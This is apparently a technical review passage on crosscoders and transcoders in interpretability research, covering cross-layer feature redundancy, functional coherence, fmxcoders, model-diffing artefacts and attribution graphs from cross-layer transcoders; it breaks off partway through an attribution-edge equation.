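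The experiment is good evidence of redundancy between layers, but the redundancy may not come from persistent features. A crosscoder also merges a cause with an effect that always follows it, as in case (c), and this lowers L0 just as much. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting. It is still a standard reference for the method, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the lower loss at a matched number of latents.

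### Later tests

Much of the later work uses crosscoders to compare models instead of layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each training snapshot of a model. Later tests of crosscoders across layers have had less favourable results than the original experiment.

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and compared them with separate SAEs. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The table shows, in percent, the variance left unexplained and the average F1 score of latents used as detectors in six text-classification tasks.

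| Model | Unexplained variance, SAEs | Unexplained variance, crosscoder | F1, SAEs | F1, crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.074 | 0.130 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.008 | 0.014 | 65.0 | 47.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.022 | 0.031 | 64.6 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.130 | 0.219 | 64.8 | 51.2 |

The larger reconstruction errors are consistent with the 18-layer experiment. The SAEs used the same training settings, so eight of them would have 512 active latents per token in total, while the crosscoder had to describe all eight vectors with 64. The low F1 scores are more worrying, because a latent that represents a persistent feature should be a good detector. Demou and colleagues attribute the low scores to low functional coherence, meaning that a typical latent's activation depends on only about two layers. They trained each crosscoder only once.

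*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* reports an even weaker result for a crosscoder. On the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the crosscoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 0.35, against 0.15 for a TopK SAE on a single layer. It had only about 200 interpretable features, against more than 3,000 for the SAE. The researchers had no official code to work from and warn that their version may not reflect the method's full performance. Their count included only activations above a fixed threshold of 15. Halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder vectors leaves a crosscoder's reconstruction unchanged, so the same threshold can be much stricter for one dictionary than for another.

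Neither comparison tests whether the model still works when it runs on the crosscoder's reconstructions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports such a test on a small language model trained on children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents and covered 17 points before and after the attention and MLP parts. The reconstructions scored above 0.9 at the first layer but only 0.13 at the last, on a scale where 1 is the original model's loss and 0 is the loss after removing that layer's MLP. The dictionary was very small, with about 90 latents per point, so a larger one might do better.

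In the same experiment, the strongest latent at an MLP neuron supplied on average only 30% of the neuron's input from latents. The neuron's output therefore depends on several latents together, and a list of active latents doesn't explain how the MLP combines them. An extra training penalty raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, which suggests that ordinary training mixes latents more than accurate reconstruction requires.

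### Where latents peak and how they drift

A latent has a decoder vector at each layer, and the lengths of these vectors show where it contributes most. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the lengths for 50 latents chosen at random from the 18-layer crosscoder. For most latents, the length peaked at one layer and declined in earlier and later layers, sometimes abruptly but often gradually. Many latents had sizeable decoder vectors at most or all layers.

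Cross-layer superposition would make a feature's strength rise gradually across layers, as each layer adds its part of the feature. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the same rise could occur if one layer created the feature and the next amplified it. A gradual decline is also ambiguous, because the crosscoder works on normalised activations, so a component that no layer changes still gets weaker as the rest of the residual stream grows.

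The decoder vectors' directions change as well. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the range with three latents. One changes direction about as fast as it weakens, one keeps a fairly stable direction wherever it is strong, and one stays strong throughout the model while its direction changes rapidly. In a random sample of 36, most latents kept their directions much better than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even between layers where their decoder vectors were long. The network therefore does more than pass these features along unchanged. Barez and colleagues take crosscoder results as a sign that models represent some features consistently across layers instead of recomputing them, but this interpretation fits the latents' activations better than their directions.

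Decoder drift can also come from a feature's consequences. Consider a single latent with activation $f$, and ignore the penalty and the biases. The decoder vector that minimises the error at layer $\ell$ is

$$d^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,h_\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]},$$

an average of everything present at that layer when the latent is active. Suppose feature A has strength 1 at layer 1 and layer 2 erases it, but on 60% of the tokens with A, layer 2 also writes an unrelated direction B with strength 1. The latent for A then gets a decoder vector of length 0.6 along B at layer 2. It seems to persist and turn, although A is gone. A separate latent for B would remove some or all of this effect, so the problem is worst in small dictionaries.

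### What an MLP does to a feature's direction

To see where the drift comes from, Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on one MLP's input and output. Its encoder takes only the residual stream before the MLP as input, while its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups based on the relative lengths of their two decoder vectors: those found only before the MLP, those found only in its output, and those shared by both.

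Latents found only in the output should represent features that the MLP computes. The encoder takes only the earlier stream as input, so a researcher can calculate how much each earlier latent contributes to an output latent by taking the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector with the output latent's encoder vector, then multiplying by the earlier latent's activation. The output latent was often more abstract than its strongest inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness in general, while each of its inputs responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional", in certain contexts.

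The shared latents give more direct evidence about drift. If an MLP simply strengthened a feature, it would write along the feature's existing direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the existing direction and the one the MLP writes along were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. They suggest that MLPs relay many features without changing their meaning but write them along a new direction.

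Such relaying could quickly rotate a feature's direction without erasing anything. If a feature has strength 1 along $p$ and the MLP adds a copy of strength 0.5 along a perpendicular direction $q$, the feature's new direction is $p + 0.5q$. Its cosine with $p$ is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, which is consistent with the 0.88 to 0.90 that Gangloff measured for concept vectors at adjacent layers.

The three groups are weaker evidence than their clear separation suggests, because Lindsey and colleagues used the summed penalty. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty had produced equally clear groups as an artefact in their comparison of two models. In the MLP experiment, the penalty could likewise remove a weak decoder vector on one side of the MLP, or split a relayed feature into two latents that seem unrelated. Repeating the experiment with BatchTopK would show how many of the apparently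 new features the MLP actually computes. The problem affects the low correlation between directions less, because that result concerns latents that kept sizeable decoder vectors on both sides.

### Windowed and weakly causal versions

Because most latents weaken with distance from their peak layer, Lindsey and colleagues tried having each latent read from and write to only a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. With $K = 1$ these are separate SAEs, and with $K = 18$ they form the full crosscoder. They hoped that a moderate window would capture most of the benefit with much less compute, but the loss changed almost linearly with $K$. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. This may be because many latents fade gradually, so any window cuts some of them off.

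In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This gives the latents an order, so researchers can trace influence between them. For example, if a latent that reads at layer 10 responds mainly to the contribution of a latent that reads at layer 1, a researcher can link the two directly. With separate SAEs, the researcher would have to follow nine copies of the same feature. In a strictly causal crosscoder, each latent writes only to activations computed after the ones it reads. Cross-layer transcoders are the main example.

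To reach the same loss, the weakly causal version needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder. The restriction on reading may explain this. If a feature appears at layer 3 on some tokens and only at layer 9 on others, a full crosscoder can use one latent for both cases, while a weakly causal one needs two, one reading at each layer.

Each latent in the weakly causal version takes less compute, however. If the reading layers are spread evenly over 18 layers, a latent has one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, compared with 36 vectors in the full version. That is 29% as many vectors, so three to four times as many latents take about the same compute. Lindsey and colleagues found the weakly causal version slightly more efficient than the full crosscoder and slightly less efficient than separate SAEs. About 90% of its vectors are in the decoder, where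 most latents are zero on any given token. Software that skips the zeros would therefore help it more than the others, and Lindsey and colleagues think it could then need less compute than separate SAEs.

### When a feature appears on a token

Lawson and colleagues rejected a single code for all layers because it can't show which layers a latent is active at for a given token. They add that attention changes the information at each token position. Early layers mainly encode the token and its position, while later ones may encode complex properties of the surrounding text, so it isn't obvious that one code should describe both. Computing the code also requires running the whole model first, which makes it harder to evaluate a single layer's reconstruction in the usual way.

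A crosscoder latent contributes $f_i\,d_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$. Only $f_i$ depends on the token, so the ratio between a latent's contributions at two layers is the same on every token. Suppose a feature appears at layer 4 on one token and at layer 8 on another, and in both cases stays at strength 1 through layer 12. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 from layer 4 to layer 12 fits the first token. With the same activation on the second token, the latent also adds the feature at layers 4 to 7, where the feature is absent, and the total squared error is 4.

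The crosscoder can avoid this error with two latents, one that starts at layer 4 and one that starts at layer 8. The active latent then shows at which layer the feature appeared. But the researcher has to work out that the two latents represent the same feature, and crosscoders were meant to make this matching unnecessary.

Weakly causal crosscoders partly address the objection. A latent that reads at layer 4 can't use information that only arises at layer 8, so if it is active, the evidence for the feature was already there at layer 4. But the latent still doesn't show where the feature ends, because its decoder vectors after layer 4 are fixed. If layer 10 erases the feature on some tokens and keeps it on others, the latent makes the same contribution on both. This limitation could be serious if the short bursts in the multi-layer SAE reflect features that really are short-lived, or minor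 if they come mostly from competition between latents.

### The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest public collection of weakly causal crosscoders. The collection includes crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They have between 64,000 and one million latents and an L0 of 50 or 150. Each crosscoder covers four layers of the residual stream, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. In the 27B model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

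The size of the decoder is a strong reason to stop at four layers. If every layer has the same number of latents and each latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, $n$ layers need $n(n+1)/2$ blocks of decoder weights, which is 10 blocks for four layers and 1,830 for sixty. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive latents, which made the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to split the decoder across many devices.

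McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by starting from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining these directly gave several latents for the same concept at different layers, so they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest. For each latent they selected, they excluded the most similar latents in later SAEs, measuring similarity by the dot product between the earlier decoder vector and the later encoder vectors. They then began training with a high L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

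Like SAE Match, this selection compares features by direction, here across layers up to 37 apart in the 27B model. A feature whose direction changes a lot over that distance could be mistaken for a new one and added to the crosscoder twice. Further training can merge the copies, but under a sparsity penalty it may also leave them separate.

During training, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer SAEs already find good approximations of what a crosscoder needs. It may also be because training usually settles on a solution near where it begins. Training crosscoders from random weights on the same four layers would help separate the two explanations. McDougall and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers, and how multi-layer dictionaries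 might help. In the largest model, the layers their crosscoders cover are 9 to 15 layers apart, so the crosscoders can show that a latent spans two distant layers but not how its direction changed in between.

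## Whether crosscoder latents depend on more than one layer

A crosscoder latent can write to many layers while reading from only one, so the lengths of its decoder vectors don't show which layers determine when it activates. Demou and colleagues measured reading and writing separately in crosscoders trained on eight adjacent middle layers.

### Two measures of spread

Norm coherence describes where a latent writes. For latent $i$, with decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it is

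$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}.$$

Functional coherence describes where the latent reads. The researchers set the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$ to zero, leave the other layers alone, and recompute the activation. Writing $f_i^{(-\ell)}$ for the new value, they define

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i - f_i^{(-\ell)}}{f_i + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell},$$

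where $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. Both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally.

A latent whose decoder vector has length 1 at each of eight layers has a norm coherence of 8. If its activation is 2.0, with 1.86 coming from layer 3 and 0.02 from each of the other seven layers, then removing layer 3 changes the activation by 93%, and removing any other layer changes it by 1%. The functional coherence is then $(0.93 + 7 \times 0.01)/0.93 = 1.08$.

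Real latents showed a similar gap, with an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2 in Pythia 410M. Their decoder lengths were more even across layers than in the 18-layer crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, where the decoder lengths of most latents peaked at one layer. That crosscoder covered the whole model and penalised decoder lengths, while Demou and colleagues covered a short range of layers and used BatchTopK, which has no such penalty.

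If the layers' contributions to a latent are all positive and add up, $S_i^\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share of the activation, and the functional coherence is 1 divided by the largest share. A coherence of 2 then means that one layer supplies half of the activation. The other half could come from one more layer or from seven layers equally, so a latent with a coherence of 2 can read from more than two layers.

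The test can also make a latent look more dependent on one layer than it is, because setting a layer to zero removes its average vector as well as the information that varies between tokens. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to a latent's input on every token and the encoder bias subtracts 3. Layer 5 has no influence on which tokens activate the latent, but setting it to zero makes every latent activation below 3 drop to zero. Replacing the layer's activations with their average would avoid this.

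The formula also averages over tokens where the latent is inactive. If removing a layer raises the activation on one such token from 0 to 0.5, the relative change is 50 million. Averaged over the 10 million tokens in the test, that token alone adds 5 to $S_i^\ell$, whereas a layer whose removal always switches the latent off has an $S_i^\ell$ of 1. Unless the code excludes these tokens, a layer that occasionally suppresses a latent could push the latent's functional coherence close to 1.

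### Factorized and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of standard crosscoders. Each layer has its own weights, which aren't linked to those of other layers, and the loss doesn't reward a latent for reading from several layers. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both properties.

The factorization replaces the separate encoder matrices with products of smaller ones. The weight that connects coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ becomes

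$$E_{j i \ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Every latent has its own matrix $B_i$, but all latents share $A_j$ and $C_\ell$, so a training update to $C_\ell$ changes how every latent reads from layer $\ell$. The decoder has the same form.

The main experiments matched the fmxcoder's total number of weights to that of a standard crosscoder, so each latent still has many adjustable weights. In Pythia 410M, a standard latent has eight encoder vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, while the fmxcoder's $B_i$ is a 302-by-27 matrix with 8,154 numbers. The factorization therefore probably changes how the weights develop in training more than what a latent can represent.

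During training, masking sets each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, usually 0.05, for every token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. Consider a latent with activation $a$ and a decoder vector of length 1 at every layer. If it reads from only one layer, it loses its whole activation on 5% of tokens, which adds an average squared error of $0.05 \times 8a^2 = 0.4a^2$. If all eight layers contribute equally, each masked layer removes only an eighth of the activation, and the average added error is about $0.07a^2$.

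Neither change alone raised functional coherence in Pythia 410M, but together they roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues argue that masking can't extend a standard latent to new layers because its weights at different layers are independent. But those weights receive a gradient whenever the latent is active and the layer is unmasked, so a standard crosscoder might only need longer training. The doubling is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test removes layers and masking trains latents to withstand that.

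The table adds the fmxcoders to the comparison of SAEs and standard crosscoders on reconstruction and text classification. Values are in the order SAE / standard crosscoder / unmasked fmxcoder / masked fmxcoder.

| Model | Unexplained variance (%) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.4 / 13.0 / 6.4 / 6.7 | 65.7 / 67.6 / 78.3 / 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.8 / 1.4 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 65.0 / 47.4 / 74.3 / 68.1 |
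| Pythia 1.4B | 2.2 / 3.1 / 2.2 / 2.3 | 64.6 / 47.0 / 78.4 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.0 / 21.9 / 13.7 / 13.9 | 64.8 / 51.2 / 81.9 / 73.0 |

Demou and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the tokens that activate each latent share a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits. The table shows how many of the 16,384 latents GPT-4o-mini clearly placed in each category.

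| Model | Shared meaning: standard / masked fmxcoder | Surface pattern: standard / masked fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 / 2,045 | 2,948 / 5,934 |
| Pythia 410M | 128 / 1,324 | 3,184 / 9,074 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 399 / 1,195 | 8,693 / 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 / 3,319 | 6,624 / 4,153 |

The fmxcoders therefore have 3 to 13 times as many latents with a shared meaning. But the judge didn't rate the unmasked fmxcoders or the SAEs, so its counts can't show whether the gain came from factorization or masking, or whether it required several layers.

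### Where the probing gain comes from

Demou and colleagues argue that latents that depend on more layers are better concept detectors. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents for US states and for words of regret or disgust had a functional coherence of about 7, while those for digits and closing brackets had a coherence of 1. These examples come from the two extremes, and the difference could come from the kind of feature. A digit is easy to recognise at any one layer, whereas several layers may build up a broader concept.

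The probing scores contradict the argument that dependence on more layers explains the fmxcoder's improvement over the standard crosscoder. The unmasked fmxcoder had the best F1 on all four models, although in Pythia 410M its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. As the masking probability in that model rose from 0 to 0.1, functional coherence rose from about 2 to 4, but F1 fell by up to 14 points. Cutting the number of factorized weights to an eighth restricted the latents, but without masking their functional coherence stayed at about 2 or below.

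Some of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. In Pythia 410M, the judge could place only 3,312 of the standard crosscoder's latents in either category, against 10,398 for the masked fmxcoder. Many of the rest may rarely activate or may respond to unrelated text. Kissane and colleagues (2024) mention in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that training crosscoders across layers was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors. Demou and colleagues ran each variant once with the same training settings, so a better-tuned standard crosscoder might close part of the gap.

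The table's comparison with SAEs is less direct than it looks. Its SAE errors and F1 scores match those that *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) had reported for one SAE at a single layer of each model. The fmxcoders' low reconstruction error is impressive because they reconstruct eight vectors with as many active latents as this SAE uses for one, but the errors aren't always measured on the same activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was trained on layer 19, while the crosscoders covered layers 9 to 16.

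The SAE's probing score also depends heavily on how the SAE selects active latents. The SAEs in the table use BatchTopK. With ordinary TopK at the same layers, Koromilas and colleagues obtained an F1 of 71.2% on Pythia 410M and 75.9% on Pythia 1.4B, both above the masked fmxcoder. They also tested an SAE whose decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of active latents. It used activations from only one layer and reached 78.0% on GPT-2, almost the same as the unmasked fmxcoder.

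GPT-2 is also an exception to the standard crosscoder's poor results. The crosscoder beat the SAE by 1.9 points on this model, mostly because it scored 85.0% against the SAE's 67.4% at identifying the language of European Parliament speeches. It did worse than the SAE on four of the other five tasks. Demou and colleagues report average functional coherence only for Pythia 410M, so it is unclear whether the GPT-2 crosscoder's latents depended on more layers.

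### When one layer is enough

A latent can reasonably read from one layer if the feature is present there and persists. If layer 2 writes a feature that no later layer erases, the streams at layers 3 to 9 all contain it. A latent can detect the feature at any one of those layers and use its decoder vectors to reconstruct it at the others. The latent would have high norm coherence and a functional coherence of 1, even though it correctly represents a feature that spans many layers. Weakly causal crosscoders read from one layer by design, so all their latents have a functional coherence of 1.

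Reading from more layers could reduce noise from other active features, but the residual stream carries much of that noise forward too. If the noise at each of $L$ layers has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the average over the layers has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (L-1)\rho}{L}.$$

Averaging over eight layers reduces the noise variance by 87.5% if the noise is independent between layers, but by only 9% if it has a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary training therefore puts little pressure on a latent to read from several layers that contain nearly the same information.

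One layer isn't enough to detect a feature that appears or disappears at different depths on different tokens, but functional coherence can't distinguish such a feature from one that persists across layers and that one layer detects well. A more direct test would check whether the latent's contribution to each layer it writes to reduces that layer's reconstruction error on the tokens where the latent is active.

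### False exclusive latents when comparing two models

Decoder lengths can also mislead researchers who use crosscoders to compare two models. For a latent with decoder vectors $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$, Minder and colleagues compute

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

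A value near 0.5 means the latent writes equally strongly to both models, and a latent with a value above 0.9 is labeled "chat-only". With the summed L1 penalty, most of these labels were wrong, because the crosscoder had either lost a useful decoder vector for the base model or split a shared concept in two.

The split can reduce the number of latents needed when a concept is active on partly different tokens in the two models. Suppose the concept is active with strength 1 in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on another 10, and only in the base model on a further 10. An accurate description needs three latents, with a shared one for the 80 tokens and an exclusive one for each group of 10. If the decoder vectors have length 1, the L1 penalty is $80 \times 2 + 10 + 10 = 180$. Two exclusive latents, each active on 90 tokens, give an equally good reconstruction with the same penalty.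 The L1 crosscoder can therefore use one fewer latent without increasing the penalty, but the concept is specific to the chat model on only 10 of the 90 tokens where the "chat-only" latent is active.

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead. The accurate description uses 100 activations over these tokens and the split one uses 180, so training favours the accurate one if the dictionary has room for the third latent.

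To find the false labels, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model, $f\,d^{\text{chat}}$, and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Dividing the base model's value by the chat model's gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 supports the "chat-only" label, and a ratio near 1 means that the concept is equally present in both models. When the label is wrong, repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the remaining error shows why. If the latent fits the error, the penalty probably removed a useful decoder vector. If it fits the reconstruction, other latents already represent the concept in the base model.

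With BatchTopK, the "chat-only" latents showed almost no sign of either problem. Minder and colleagues also added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own output. They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$. Near the start of the responses, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher $\Delta$ did no better than those with lower values, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the important ones. Using all their latents, both crosscoders closed about the same share of the gap, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, even though $\Delta$ was a poor guide to which of its latents mattered.

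BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors latents shared by both models. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting active latents separately for each model, but most of the additional "chat-only" latents were not truly specific to the chat model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that the bias becomes serious after narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's activations only slightly and on few tokens, so that shared latents take most of the active slots. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that aren't shared and adds a loss for predicting the difference between the models.

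### From models to layers

The L1 penalty could also create latents that falsely appear exclusive to certain layers, because features that start at different layers on different tokens overlap only partly between layers, which encourages splitting. Some apparently layer-specific latents in the 18-layer crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues could therefore be artefacts. BatchTopK should make these artefacts rarer, but its bias towards shared latents should be stronger with eight layers than with two models. With eight layers, a latent that reduces the error by 0.2 at each layer reduces it by 1.6 in total, so it is favoured over one that reduces the error by 1.0 at a single layer. This bias may have contributed to the high norm coherence that Demou and colleagues measured.

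Limited dictionary size could make exclusive latents harder to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In artificial data, exclusive latents became this active only when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features. A shared latent helps reconstruct both models, which makes it twice as useful as an exclusive one, so when space is limited the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it combines several features. In a crosscoder trained on eight layers, a latent exclusive to one layer could be at up to an eightfold disadvantage.

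Low functional coherence is a different problem from false exclusivity, although Demou and colleagues describe it as the cross-layer version of the same failure. Minder and colleagues found latents that seem to write to only one model although the concept is present in both. Demou and colleagues found latents that write to all eight layers but activate mainly because of one or two of them. Switching to BatchTopK can't solve the second problem, because Demou and colleagues' crosscoders already used it.

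Latent scaling would need to be modified to test layers. It uses the chat model's decoder vector to look for a concept in the base model, which works if the concept has a similar direction in both. Kissane and colleagues found closely aligned decoder vectors for the vast majority of shared latents in the two versions of Gemma 2 2B. Directions drift substantially across layers, so using one layer's decoder vector at another layer could miss a feature that is still present. Researchers could estimate a new direction at each layer from the reconstruction error $e_\ell$ on tokens where the latent is active, as $\mathbb{E}[f e_\ell]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, and test on separate text whether adding it reduces the error. A clear reduction at a layer where the decoder vector is zero would mean that the crosscoder had cut the latent off too early, or had left out a consequence of the feature that always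 appears with it.

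## Transcoders that write to one layer or to many

SAEs and crosscoders reconstruct activation vectors. They can show that one feature is present before an MLP and another after it, but not how the MLP computed the later one. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents can replace the MLP when explaining how the network works. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents at each layer help predict the output of that layer's MLP and those of later MLPs.

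### Predicting an MLP's output from its input

Suppose an MLP writes feature C with strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of features A and B. SAEs trained on activations before and after the MLP could find all three features. To connect them, a researcher could take the derivative of C's strength with respect to A's. This derivative is 1 when A and B both have strength 1, but 0 when A has strength 1 and B is absent, so the measured effect of A on C depends on the prompt. A transcoder can learn the rule for every input with a single latent that detects A and B with a weight of 1 each, has a bias of −1.5 and writes C.

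A real MLP spreads such a rule over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore argue that SAEs can't describe an MLP's general behaviour. An experiment on one input might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames do the same. For an MLP with input $x$, their transcoder computes

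$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its training target, which is $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. With a transcoder at every layer, latent $i$ at one layer contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the encoder value of latent $j$ at a later layer on the same token, where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of latent $j$. The dot product depends only on the weights, so $z_i$ is the only factor that changes with the text.

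The same method works for token embeddings. For one latent at GPT-2's first MLP, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by every token's embedding, which didn't require running any text through the model. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoder latents seem no harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind test on one layer of Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, a difference too small to favour either method.

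### One reading layer and many output layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, based their explanations of language models on CLTs. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ that MLP's output. The CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k.$$

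The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is a sum of contributions from latents that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

Each latent's activation still depends only on the stream at one layer, although its outputs span several. A CLT is therefore a set of separate dictionaries, one per reading layer, that jointly predict the outputs. Like a weakly causal crosscoder, it needs separate latents for a feature that first appears at different layers on different tokens.

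Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, a^\ell_i\right),$$

where $\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$ is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined into one, and $c$ is a constant. This penalty favours latents that write to many layers. Suppose four MLPs in a row write the same feature with strength 1, and $c = 1$. Four latents that each cover one layer have a total penalty of $4\tanh(1) = 3.05$ times $\lambda$. A single latent has a joined length of 2 and a penalty of $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ times $\lambda$. The summed penalty that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used for crosscoders would have been the same in both cases.

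A CLT's decoder vectors also mean something different from a crosscoder's. A crosscoder has to rebuild a persistent feature at every layer, even if no layer changes it. An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, so a CLT latent needs no decoder vector at layers where the residual stream carries the feature forward unchanged. Long decoder vectors at many layers therefore suggest that many MLPs keep writing something related to the feature.

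One reason for a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to write to many layers is that the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, so normalisation shrinks what earlier layers wrote. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a model therefore has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it readable, and that one CLT latent can account for all of this amplification. In their CLTs, some latents wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly through to the last layer, and most were in between.

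### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues tested CLTs by running the original network with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's prediction, while attention worked as usual. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 were active per token. With this CLT, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

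Errors build up in this test because each layer of the replacement model receives a vector changed by earlier prediction errors, whereas the CLT learned from the original model's activations. The individual predictions were fairly accurate, with an average normalised error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a CLT with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7% even with 235 active latents per token.

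Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model to explain the original model's behaviour on a single prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model used on that prompt. It also adds back, as a constant, the transcoder's error in predicting each MLP's output, so its final output equals the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the latents capture the model's computation, because the error terms would produce it with any dictionary, even an empty one.

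### Attribution graphs

With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one latent on another's encoder value is linear. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes are active latents, token embeddings, prediction errors and candidate output tokens. For a latent $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a latent $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$, the edge is

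$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t,$$

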